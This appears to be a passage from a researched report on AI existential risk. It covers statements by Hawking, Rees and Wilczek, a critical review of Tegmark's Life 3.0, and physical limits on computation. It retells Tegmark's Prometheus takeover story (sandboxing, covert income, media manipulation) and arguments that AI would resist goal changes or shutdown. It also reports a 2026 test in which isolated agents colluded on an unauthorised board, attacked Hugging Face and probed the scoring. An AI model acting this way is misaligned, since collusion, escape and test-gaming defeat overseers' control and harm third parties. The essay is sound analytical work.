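In 2023 Rees signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation announced it on 30 May (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The list of signatories places Rees under "Other Notable Figures" and Tegmark, by then, under "AI Scientists".

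Rees could sign the statement even though he expected machines to take over in a few centuries, because it doesn't specify when AI would become dangerous. It also places AI "alongside" other dangers without ranking them, so he could still think, as he had twenty years earlier, that a pandemic was the more urgent problem.

### Wilczek

Wilczek, who suggested the op-ed, has received the least attention of the three for what he said afterwards. His reply to the Edge question is only about 400 words long, but it contains the most specific account of how AI might go wrong.

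Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, started from the idea that the mind arises from matter, which Francis Crick called the "Astonishing Hypothesis". If that is right, he argued, all intelligence is machine intelligence, and artificial intelligence differs from natural intelligence only in how it came about. He admitted that "only" understated the differences. A brain uses a vast number of slow, noisy units that fire at the same time, while most computers perform very fast operations one after another. But he saw the two converging, and felt that his laptop was already part of his memory and of his "mathematical digestive system".

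His second observation was that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion" but of a particular human culture, whose values it reflects. This is surprising, because the op-ed he had co-written eight months earlier compared the arrival of superintelligence with the arrival of aliens. He could hold both views, since the op-ed's comparison was about how badly people were preparing, not where the machines would come from. Still, someone who thinks AI reflects the people who make it will look for the danger in those people.

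In his third observation, Wilczek took the philosopher David Hume's principle that reason is the slave of the passions and restated it as "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." On this view, a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so one should ask who will give powerful AI its incentives and what those will be.

Military AI, meaning artificial soldiers, drones and other autonomous systems, alarmed him most. Its designers will want it to be alert to threats and good at fighting them. Those values are sensible for a soldier, but if they go even slightly wrong they become paranoia and aggression, and researchers could end up creating whole armies of clever, vicious paranoiacs. He thought this was the most plausible way for incentives to fail, because armed forces have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel that they must compete with each other. He noted that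 they, too, were therefore anticipating threats and preparing to fight them.

This argument is also about misalignment, but it differs from Hawking's. The engineer in Hawking's example kills the ants by accident while doing something else. Wilczek's machines attack people because their makers made that part of the task and misjudged how much of it to ask for. This could happen without a drive for resources or an intelligence explosion. It also requires much less than superintelligence, so the danger could come sooner.

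Wilczek's scenario also combines the op-ed's short-term risks, which depend on who controls AI, with its long-term risks, which depend on whether anyone can control it. An autonomous weapon is a short-term risk as soon as an army switches it on, and becomes a long-term one if its suspicion of enemies spreads to everyone who might turn it off. Wilczek didn't say how likely this was, or how a drone's values would drift so far without anyone noticing. He only said that preventing it would take "careful restraint and tact".

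Wilczek also differed from Hawking on malice. In an essay for the collection *Possible Minds*, he asked whether artificial intelligence could be conscious, creative or evil. *Frank Wilczek's simple answer to three contentious questions about AI*, on bobmorris.biz, quotes his reply that it would be very surprising if the answers were not "Yes, Yes, and Yes." If human minds are matter and some of them are evil, he saw no reason why a mind made of other matter could not be evil too, though this argument does not show that evil machines are likely.

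Wilczek (2019), in the July talk *Ecology of Intelligence*, his longest treatment of the subject, compared natural and artificial intelligence as pieces of engineering. He said machines are faster, correct their errors better, can take in huge amounts of information at once, and don't die. People can also add parts to them, such as an ultraviolet camera. To show the difference in speed, he compared a transistor's 10 billion operations a second with the brain's limit of about 40 images a second, above which a film looks continuous, and called this a factor of at least a billion. The factor is actually 250 million, and the comparison isn't quite fair because it sets a single computer component against a person's whole visual system.

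He found it almost paradoxical that machines with such advantages weren't doing better. He explained that brains have far richer connections, with thousands of links per neuron compared with perhaps a hundred per unit on a chip. Brains also grow their tens of billions of units by self-reproduction, then learn by strengthening some connections and discarding others as they deal with the world. Engineers had nothing like this, so he said that machines would "fortunately" take "decades, if not centuries" to overtake people.

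The word "fortunately" matters because his remedy depends on the delay. He thought it very misguided to suppose that anyone could program morality into a machine. People learn to walk, speak and see in three dimensions largely by interacting with the world. They can't explain how they do these things, and they understand even less about how they learn right from wrong. Machines would have to learn it the same way, over a long period in which ordinary people, enhanced people and many kinds of AI lived together and adapted to each other in what he called an "ecology of intelligence".

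Wilczek saw in the discussion after the talk an example of the danger of trying to solve complicated problems by pure thought, without practical experience. The political scientist Robert Axelrod said that self-driving cars were already ten times better than human drivers, then withdrew the figure a moment later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked in the area, said the figure was way off and that the car industry had completely changed its predictions within the past three months.

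He may well be right about morality, but his forecast has held up poorly. AI has advanced very fast since 2019 on conventional semiconductor chips, without the new kind of engineering he thought was missing. If the change takes only years, there may be no long coexistence to learn from.

By 2025 Wilczek supported a much stricter measure. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, names Wilczek among the Nobel laureates who signed, and says that leading AI experts think such systems are less than ten years away. The statement itself gives no date, so his signature doesn't prove that he now agrees with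 them, but it would be strange for him to want a ban in 2025 if he still thought the technology was centuries away.

### Where they differed

| | Hawking | Rees | Wilczek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood of disaster** | No figure; AI will be the best or worst thing ever to happen to us | No figure; a machine takeover is "quite likely", but may not be a disaster | No figure; incentives could go wrong in many ways |
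| **Timescale** | Within 100 years (May 2015); nobody can be sure (October 2015) | A few centuries | Decades, if not centuries (2019) |
| **Main danger** | A very capable system with the wrong goals | A machine with its own goals that gets into the world's networks | Military AI that becomes paranoid |
| **Remedy** | Early research on making AI beneficial | Guidelines for responsible innovation | Slow coexistence and learning (2019); a ban until it is safe (2025) |

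The first row is the least informative because none of the three gave a probability of an AI catastrophe in these statements. Rees's "50-50" from 2003 covered every kind of threat to civilisation. Hawking's "best or worst" isn't a probability, although it sounds like even odds. It also leaves out everything in between, such as a technology that, like cars, turns out to be very useful and somewhat harmful. It is therefore hard to say which of them was the most worried. Hawking sounded the most worried, but he also sounded worried about other threats, such as asteroids.

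Hawking, Rees and Wilczek differed less on timescales than one might expect from the headlines. In the five years after the op-ed, none of them predicted superintelligence within a decade or two. Hawking wanted people to start early on a problem that might be far away, and readers who thought he was saying the end was near misunderstood him.

The deepest disagreement was between Hawking and Wilczek, who had both signed the op-ed, over whether anyone could solve the problem in advance. Hawking wanted researchers to work out how to give AI the right goals before anyone switched it on. If a machine could improve itself as fast as he feared, there would be no second attempt. In 2019 Wilczek thought that working it out beforehand was the wrong approach, and that people would learn to live with intelligent machines by living with them and making mistakes.

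If Hawking was right about the speed, Wilczek's slow education of the machines will never happen. Starting the research decades early may not help much if Wilczek was right about morality, since the researchers will lack the experience they most need. The ban that Wilczek supported in 2025 would allow more time, which both of them wanted. But it would also require scientists to agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it, and Wilczek's own account of how people learn such things makes it unclear how they could.

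## What does Life 3.0 argue, and how was it received?

In *Life 3.0*, published in August 2017, Tegmark explained how a very clever machine could become dangerous, steps that the 2014 op-ed had left out. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Barack Obama listed it among his favourite books of 2018.

Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* for people new to the subject, and told AI researchers they could skip almost all of the second chapter. He called the future of life with AI "the most important conversation of our time" and ranked it above climate change, war and poverty. He defended this ranking only in a footnote, arguing that climate change might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years, while many experts expected AI to have a greater impact within decades.

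### Life, intelligence and matter

The title comes from a way of classifying living things by how much of themselves they can design. Tegmark defines life as any process that can keep its complexity and copy itself, so a machine could qualify. A living thing's hardware is its body, and its software is the knowledge and rules it uses to decide what to do. In Life 1.0, evolution supplies both. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its DNA contains a rule for changing direction when the sugar gets thinner, and it can't learn a better rule. People are Life 2.0. Evolution still shapes their bodies, but they design much of their software by learning. Life 3.0, which did not exist when he wrote the book, would design its hardware as well.

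Tegmark estimates that human DNA holds about a gigabyte of information, while the connections in a brain can hold about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much. DNA therefore can't hold enough information for a baby to be born speaking perfect English. Tegmark admits that the boundaries between his stages of life are fuzzy. Mice might be Life 1.1, and people with pacemakers and artificial knees might be 2.1.

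The labels are new, but Hawking had been saying since 2001 that machines can change much faster than evolved bodies. The labels also make Life 3.0 sound like the next release of a product, though two earlier stages are no evidence that a third will follow. In *Prometheus Wired*, a hostile essay for New Left Review, Impett traced the scheme to present-day computers, which keep hardware and software completely separate. Brains store what they learn by changing their own connections, so someone who learns French has altered both their hardware and their software.

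Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Since there are many possible goals, he argues, no single number such as an IQ can measure it. One program is more intelligent than another if it does at least as well at every goal and better at one or more. By this standard, most pairs of minds can't be ranked. For example, a program that plays only chess is neither more nor less intelligent than one that plays only Go.

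He then argues for substrate independence, the claim that computation depends on the pattern of information processing and not on the material that carries it out. He starts with memory. A ball on a surface with sixteen valleys stays in the valley it rolls into, so its position can record any number from 1 to 16. Anything with many long-lasting states can store information in the same way, including a book, a brain or a hard drive. For computation, he uses two standard results. Engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of one simple part, called a NAND gate, and Turing showed that any computer with a certain minimum set of operations can do whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory.

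If thinking is computation, then silicon can think. The op-ed had asserted this in one sentence as a point about physical law, but most of the argument is computer science, and Impett credits the term "substrate-independent" to Bostrom. The physics is in the chapter on the next billion years, where Tegmark calculates how much energy and computing power a civilisation could draw from stars and black holes. The limits he finds are far above anything engineers have built.

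None of this makes a machine dangerous. Tegmark argues that the danger follows from ability because a superintelligence is "by definition" better at accomplishing its goals than people are at theirs, "and will therefore prevail." This argument skips a step, because what anyone can accomplish depends on what they control as well as on how well they think. A general with an army gets more done than a cleverer general without one. If "intelligence" includes control of such resources, then a brilliant program on an isolated computer isn't superintelligent yet. If it doesn't, Tegmark needs to explain how the program gets them.

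### The Omega Team

His explanation is the short story that opens the book. In it, the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a large company, has built an AI system called Prometheus. It lags far behind people in many areas, including social skills, but the team has made it extraordinary at programming AI systems. They got the idea from Good. A machine that can improve machines doesn't need other skills at first, because it can teach itself those later.

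In Tegmark's story, the team launches Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning. It finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, is running version 5.0 at two, and reaches version 10.0 by nightfall. Tegmark writes that progress seemed to be accelerating, but the version numbers rise at a fairly steady rate of about one an hour, or slightly slower. The acceleration has to come from how much each version improves on the last, which he assumes without argument, so this part of the story gives readers who doubt the intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds.

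The team's first income comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market where anonymous workers do small jobs such as transcribing recordings. Every dollar they spend on computing earns them more than two within about eight hours. They stop growing at a million dollars a day to avoid attention. This step illustrates that software can earn money without a body or a legal identity.

Computer games would earn far more, perhaps $10 billion before long, but a security specialist talks the team out of them. The team has kept Prometheus off the internet and runs the software it writes inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates a whole computer. For the transcription work, the virtual machine receives one audio file and returns one text document, and then the team wipes the machine's memory. A game can't run under these conditions because it needs full use of the player's computer. The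 Omegas can give up this income because nobody is close behind them, but a company in a race might decide differently.

The team makes animated films, which bring in $10 million a day after one month and over $100 million after three. With the money they hire scientists and engineers at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, a machine in a locked room, pretending that the reports come from colleagues elsewhere. Within two years these people have built far better computers than any that existed before. Prometheus can now in effect do physical work, by instructing people who don't know whom they are working for.

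In the last, political step, the team runs free news channels that win people's trust with excellent reporting and then start to persuade them. Parties that adopt the team's seven slogans, among them democracy, tax cuts and open borders, win elections around the world. Tegmark explains that the slogans' real purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. A humanitarian alliance that the team controls gradually becomes a world government, and the story breaks off with the question of what the Omegas plan to do next.

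Like the machine in the op-ed, Prometheus out-invents researchers and manipulates leaders. The Omegas consider the stock market, where the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions, but they earn more from their own products. They never need new weapons. The Omegas control Prometheus throughout, and by the end these few people hold all the power. Tegmark discusses the machine's escape only in a later chapter, where, according to Impett, he insists that it would be bound to happen eventually.

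Each step is fairly believable, but the plan needs all of them. The team has to avoid being exposed by a tax inspector, spy or disgruntled employee, whole nations have to be open to persuasion, and Prometheus's designs have to work with almost no trial and error. If there were ten steps and each had an 80% chance of success, the plan would work about one time in ten. However, a superhuman planner could try another route whenever one failed. The story is therefore better evidence that an AI system could gain power without robots than that anyone could take over the world in this way.

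### Routes to superintelligence, and what comes after

Prometheus represents a fast takeoff, in which one system pulls ahead of all others. Tegmark also considers a slow takeoff with several competing powers, and he discusses cyborgs (human-machine hybrids) and uploads (human minds copied into computers). Much of this comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which covers it in more detail.

Tegmark illustrates the turning point with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and physical coordination on the peaks. Tegmark adds that the height of AI design matters most, because once the water covers it, machines can improve AI themselves.

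He describes a system past this point as having universal intelligence, by analogy with Turing's universal computers. He means that, given enough time and resources, it could make itself as good at any task as any other mind. Unlike Turing's result, the claim that skill at designing AI can be turned into every other skill is unproven.

*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the twelve outcomes that Tegmark describes. In "Enslaved God", people confine a superintelligence and use it to produce unimaginable wealth, for good or ill. This is roughly where the Omega story stops. In "Conquerors", the AI decides that humans are a threat or a waste of resources and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. In "Gatekeeper", people build one superintelligence whose only task is to prevent anyone from building another. In "1984", a human surveillance state prevents superintelligence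 by banning certain kinds of AI research. In "Descendants", machines replace people but give them such a graceful exit that the people feel like proud parents.

Tegmark had used parents to make the opposite point two years before. In *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), his answer to the Edge question that Rees and Wilczek also answered, he listed "Humans deserve to be replaced" among the ill-informed views that were drowning out serious discussion. He suggested asking any parent how they would feel about someone replacing their child with a machine. *Life 3.0* treats the question as open, which is fairer to people like Rees, who expected machine successors and didn't seem to mind.

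The twelve outcomes are one of the more original parts of the book, though some of their elements come from Bostrom. They are also less gloomy than one might expect. A superintelligence kills or cages people against their will in only two of them, "Conquerors" and "Zookeeper", although Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, a later review of a book by Russell, describes *Life 3.0* as mostly about ways a superintelligence might be horrible to us. Humanity survives in "Gatekeeper" and "1984", but both might count as existential catastrophes because they permanently close off much of what humanity could have become. Tegmark asks readers which outcome they would prefer, and the summary gives no odds for any.

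### Goals

The chapter on goals matters most for existential risk. *Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt the Future of Life Institute published that August, divides alignment into three unsolved problems: making AI learn human goals, adopt them and retain them.

Learning people's goals is hard because people leave much unsaid. If you tell a self-driving car to get you to the airport as fast as possible, you might arrive "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". A machine therefore has to work out what people want from what they do. Tegmark describes Russell's preferred method, inverse reinforcement learning, which treats every decision as evidence about the goals of the person who made it. One decision isn't enough, because a machine that sees a firefighter run into a burning building and save a baby might conclude that she values the baby's life, was cold, or wanted exercise. After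 watching many people in many situations, it could rule out the implausible explanations.

This problem looks easier now than it did in 2017. Language models learn from ordinary text what people take for granted, including that passengers dislike vomit. The problem remains unsolved because people often act against their own goals and disagree about what to want.

An AI system can understand someone's goals without sharing them, just as a voter can understand a politician's goals and still vote for someone else. Tegmark argues that people may have very little time to give a self-improving system the right goals. At first the system is too simple to understand them, and once it does, it may be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing the goals it has. If its intelligence grows fast, the time between these two stages might be only days or hours. One proposed solution is corrigibility, which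 means building a system from the start so that it doesn't care if people switch it off or change its goals.

The interval between an AI understanding human goals and being able to resist shutdown could also be much longer than Tegmark feared. It is short only if both abilities arrive together, and language models could discuss human goals fluently years before any of them had much ability to resist a shutdown. That gives engineers more time, which is useful only if they know what to do with it.

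For the third problem, Tegmark begins with Omohundro's argument that a system will protect its own goals. If its goals changed, it would stop working towards its current ones, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Tegmark asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones.

He explains the related argument about survival and resources with a computer game in which a robot's only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot avoids a bomb because it can't save sheep if it is destroyed. It explores to find a shorter path, and on the way it picks up a potion that makes it faster and a gun to shoot the wolf. Its goal is kind, but pursuing it leads the robot to protect itself and acquire a weapon. This is a good answer to the biologist on Reddit who thought that only evolved creatures would behave that way. Like Hawking's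 reply, though, it assumes a system that plans ahead for a single goal.

Tegmark then goes furthest beyond his sources, arguing against Omohundro that a system may discover that its goal makes no sense as it becomes more intelligent and builds a better model of the world. For example, its programmers might want it to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It might start by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discover that souls don't exist, so that it could no longer use its goal to decide what to do. Tegmark suspects that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could fail in the same way.

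He also asks readers to imagine that ants had built them to protect anthills, and to consider whether they would do so for the rest of their lives or find something more interesting. This example is weaker than the souls example because it relies on the reader's human boredom, which a machine need not have. If the souls example is right, nobody can count on a friendly system staying friendly, but a system with a bad goal is also less certain to keep it.

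Tegmark concluded that researchers should start on all three problems long before anyone builds a superintelligence, but he didn't want to slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also aimed to speed up safety research and "not to impede" the technology. The institute had abandoned that position by the time it called for a ban in 2025.

### The myths

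Tegmark thought that misunderstandings kept people from discussing the real disagreements among AI researchers. He sorted participants in the debate into three camps. Techno-sceptics thought superhuman AI was hundreds of years away. Digital utopians expected it this century and welcomed it. The beneficial-AI movement, which included Tegmark and Russell, also expected it this century but thought a good outcome would take work. The leading utopian in his account was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At a party in California in July 2015, Page argued to Elon Musk that digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution, and accused him of being "specieist" for favouring carbon-based life.

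The myths include the three that Tegmark saw behind the Daily Mail's headline about Hawking. He used the comparison with ants and a dam to counter the fear of evil machines. The comparison appears in Tegmark's Edge answer from January 2015, before Hawking's Reddit answers that October, so Hawking's most memorable comparison about AI was probably Tegmark's, or one they shared.

Some of the "myths" are open questions. Tegmark dismisses the belief that machines can't have goals by pointing to a heat-seeking missile, which behaves as if its goal were to hit a target. The missile does show that a machine can have a goal in this sense, but it doesn't protect itself or gather resources, so having such a goal isn't enough to produce the behaviour he fears. A critic who says that machines lack goals may mean that they don't make long-term plans of their own, which the missile example doesn't refute.

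He also calls it a myth that anyone knows when superhuman AI will arrive. His evidence is a poll of the AI researchers at a conference his institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Asked by what year there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI, they gave a median answer of 2055, and some guessed it would take hundreds of years. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a web page with almost the same text, gives the median in the same poll as 2045. One of these figures is presumably a mistake, and ten years is a large difference for a number that people quoted as the experts' view.

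### What readers wanted

Tegmark invited anyone to fill in an online survey about the future he had described. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people. The survey asked when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether people wanted superintelligence, and who should be in control if it came. It also asked whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of the twelve outcomes people preferred.

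The respondents had chosen to visit the website of an institute concerned with AI risk, and many had presumably heard of the book, so they may have differed from the public in many ways. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point, but that figure does not apply to a self-selected sample. Recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not have made the sample more representative.

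The wording may also have influenced the answers. Before being asked whether they wanted superintelligence, people read that everything we love about civilisation is arguably the product of intelligence, and that machines might help us do even better. They then read that some people worry about control. The survey was a good way to get readers thinking about their own preferences, but it can't show what the public wanted. The Future of Life Institute used a better method for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), commissioning a national survey of 2,000 American adults.

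### The reviews

Of the book's reviewers, Russell (2017) knew the most about AI and had the closest ties to Tegmark. He had written the op-ed with Tegmark, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) lists him as a member of the institute's advisory board. In his review for Nature, *Artificial intelligence*, he found Tegmark's analysis of jobs "compelling" and noted that economists such as Paul Krugman shared it. In that part of the book, a horse predicts new jobs for horses because there have always been new ones before, but most of the horses became pet food. Russell thought the analysis still left open what kind of economy people should aim for when machines do most of the work.

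Haym Hirsh, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was a more independent reviewer. In *Science* he called the book "highly readable" and said that it clarified the many faces of AI. In the extract on the website of the publisher, Penguin Random House, he also recommended it as a complement to *The Second Machine Age* on economics and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for "the more detailed analysis" of how AI might surpass the human level.

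The historian Yuval Noah Harari reviewed *Life 3.0* for The Guardian, and Gulf News republished the review as *We are ignoring the AI apocalypse*. He praised Tegmark for dispelling the myth of the evil robot, but thought the book paid too little attention to biotechnology. He argued that fairly crude AI would be able to predict people's feelings and manipulate their desires long before superintelligence arrived, and that the result might be "apocalypse by shopping". He also doubted that many readers would follow Tegmark in thinking on a cosmic scale when governments could barely plan decades ahead.

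Physicists and the general press mostly reviewed the book favorably. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI* called the case persuasive and the argument well reasoned. In The Wall Street Journal's *When Machines Run Amok* (2017), Frank Rose partly credited Tegmark for the idea's growing acceptance. The Christian Science Monitor thought that much of the book would "quietly terrify his readers", though probably unintentionally, even though Tegmark had often complained about scaremongering.

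The sharpest technical criticism came from Impett, a digital humanities researcher, who complained that the book has more detail about the Milky Way than about how machine-learning systems work, and that Tegmark shows no interest in the practical difficulties of building a superintelligence. He thought this was typical of physicists who popularise science, and placed Tegmark in a tradition running from Carl Sagan to Hawking and Rees. The complaint is largely fair, because Tegmark explains at length why a thinking machine is possible but leaves open how anyone would build one.

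Impett also accused Tegmark of confusing Turing's result, that any computer can run any program, with the idea that a program can learn about the world without a body. Many AI researchers, Impett wrote, would doubt that a machine could do so from Wikipedia and Twitter instead of by touching things. His logic was right, but he was perhaps unfair to the book, because in its first chapter Tegmark says only that a misaligned system needs no robotic body to cause trouble.

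### How its expectations have held up

Later developments have supported Tegmark's view that an AI can learn from text. Prometheus gets its knowledge from a stored copy of much of the web, including Wikipedia, Twitter and some of YouTube. Today's leading models learned mainly from similar material, and they now write software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They have done this without bodies, although much of their later training consists of trying things out on computers, which is a form of direct interaction.

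His guess that AI would soon matter to AI research was also good. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. But this took years of gradual improvement, whereas Prometheus did it in a day. No company has a secret lead like the Omegas' either. Several have similar capabilities, and models that anyone can download are some months behind, so events so far resemble Tegmark's slow, competitive route more than his opening story. Moravec's landscape has been less accurate. It put theorem proving in the foothills and social interaction on the peaks, but machines could hold fluent conversations with millions of people before they could prove hard new theorems.

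The dates in Life 3.0 now look too late. Tegmark reported a median forecast of 2055 for human-level AI and said that most people who worried about superhuman AI thought it was at least decades away. He defined human-level AI as able to do any cognitive task at least as well as people, and no system can do that yet. On the Remote Labor Index, which sets AI agents real freelance projects, Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its best result was 41.3%, the share of projects on which the work was at least as good as a professional's. A year earlier the best agent had scored 2.5%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects a longer wait, has a median of 2040 for full automation, fifteen years before Tegmark's figure.

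The public's guesses at the time were much earlier. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, Americans gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2026, while the median AI expert in another survey gave the same odds by 2061. 2026 has almost passed without it, but that doesn't refute a 50% forecast. If either the AI Futures Project or Erdil is roughly right, the public will have been closer than the experts.

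Tegmark expected confinement to be difficult, and it has been. He also imagined developers so afraid of an escape that they gave up billions of dollars to prevent one, but real companies connected their systems to the internet and sold them to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

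## Does physics tell us anything about the risk from AI?

Impett's complaint that *Life 3.0* has more detail about the Milky Way than about machine learning matters for some parts of the case for AI risk and hardly at all for others. The case makes six claims:

1. Superintelligence is possible.
2. It could be much faster than a human brain.
3. It could come soon.
4. Its goals could go wrong.
5. People might be unable to stop it.
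6. Work done now would reduce the danger.

Physicists know a lot about what physical systems can compute and how fast. Their training helps much less with predicting when advanced AI will arrive, what goals it will have and whether people will be able to control it, although it may affect how they think about a danger of this size.

### Whether matter can outdo a brain

The 2014 op-ed claimed, without elaborating, that no physical law stops particles from computing better than a brain. One way to check this is to calculate how much computing physics would allow on a brain's power supply. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026) gives that supply as 20 watts, enough for a dim light bulb.

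In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least energy it takes to erase one bit of information, a single 0 or 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so its earlier value can no longer be read from it. But the laws that govern the bit's atoms never turn two different states into the same one, so the lost information ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The minimum energy is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69.

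At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A device running on 20 watts at this limit could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on AI risk, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared physical limits on computing with the brain. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. Each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, for a total of at most 10^15 signals a second. A 20-watt device at Landauer's limit could erase 7 million bits for each of those signals, which suggests that physics allows much more computation than the brain performs.

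Not everyone agrees that there is room to improve on the brain's energy efficiency. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, a 2026 paper, models the brain and puts the power it spends on computing and communication at only 1.26 times Landauer's limit. The result depends on how many bits the brain is assumed to erase. The model assumes that each new electrical waveform erases the last one, and it uses its own maximum estimate of the information involved. This comes to about 8 × 10^20 bits a second, or nearly a million per signal even if there are 10^15 signals a second.

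*Brain activity and cognition* reaches the opposite conclusion based on measurements of blowflies, whose visual system uses about 5 × 10^−14 joules per bit, some 17 million times Landauer's limit. This figure seems the better guide, even though it comes from flies, because it is based on information that an animal's nerves actually carry. Most of the experts who spoke to Carlsmith about it also thought the brain was far from the limit.

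Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that an operation can in principle be done without dissipating energy if its input can be recovered from its output, as when a 0 is flipped to a 1 and a 1 to a 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only operations of this kind. No one has built a useful machine that works this way, and Michael Frank, a specialist whom Carlsmith consulted, thought it would take far more precise engineering than today's best devices have.

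Ordinary chips may not need such a breakthrough. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the standard kind of silicon chip could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023. On 20 watts, a chip at that limit would do nearly 10^17 very low-precision operations a second, which is the top of the range (10^13 to 10^17) that Carlsmith thought would plausibly match a brain. Ho et al.'s estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but it makes it hard to argue that brains have an advantage no machine could overcome, especially since machines can use more than 20 watts.

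In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell disputed a report in which a group called AI100 said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* quotes him asking what evidence there could be that "no physically possible arrangement of atoms" outperforms the human brain.

Russell's question is a good reply, because evidence that a better brain is impossible would require a physical law that made the brain special, and nothing in Landauer's or Lloyd's work suggests one. But the question only removes an objection, since the fact that nobody can prove a better brain is impossible doesn't mean that anybody can build one.

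Even some determined sceptics of AI risk accept that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski did so in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk that makes fun of fears about AI. He compared the brain to a cheetah, which must have looked unbeatably fast to people who had never seen a motorcycle.

Cegłowski mentioned one well-known dissenter, Roger Penrose, who worked with Hawking on black holes. Penrose believes that something happens in the brain at the quantum level that ordinary computers can't reproduce. If so, Tegmark's claim of substrate independence is wrong about ordinary computers. But that doesn't refute the op-ed's claim, because brains are made of particles too, and an engineer could in principle build a machine that used the same effect.

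### Whether it would be faster

Neurons are slow compared with computer chips. On average a synapse receives a signal once a second or less, and even a busy neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. The clock of the H100, one of the leading AI chips of 2023, ticks 1.83 billion times a second.

Ho and colleagues point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one of those ticks. That is about the length of a human brain. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a nerve signal would take 1.6 milliseconds to go the same distance, or about 3 million ticks of the chip's clock. Signals in a chip travel more slowly than light, because each wire takes time to charge, but they are still much faster than nerve signals.

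We can't infer from clock speed alone how much faster than a person a machine would think, because one clock cycle isn't a thought and the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. Wilczek's comparison of a transistor with the human eye encourages the unsupported conclusion that the machine would think millions of times faster.

Carlsmith thought that 10^15 floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of two numbers) a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Its parts are millions of times faster than neurons, but if Carlsmith was right, the whole chip does about as much computation as one brain.

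How fast a machine thinks therefore depends on how many operations each thought takes, whether many chips can share the work, and how quickly data can be moved. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may use about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while fetching them from memory uses roughly 64,000 times as much energy. A chip with very fast arithmetic can spend much of its time waiting for data.

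Even so, the claim about speed is probably right. Language models already write a page in less time than most people need to read it. But we know this from using them, since nobody could have worked out how long a page would take from a clock rate alone.

### How high the ceiling is, and what it leaves out

In 2000, Lloyd mainly wanted to find the most that one kilogram of matter could ever compute. He started from the quantum mechanical result that a system with average energy E needs at least a time πħ/2E to change to a fully distinguishable state. Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule seconds. Every operation needs such a change, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second.

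By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules. That energy limits a one-kilogram computer to about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among more components doesn't raise the total, because each component then works more slowly.

Lloyd called this machine the "ultimate laptop". It computes with all the energy normally contained in its mass, and Lloyd wrote that its memory "looks like a thermonuclear explosion". He warned that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach such limits. He called Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power that Hawking had relied on in 2001, a law "of human ingenuity, not of nature."

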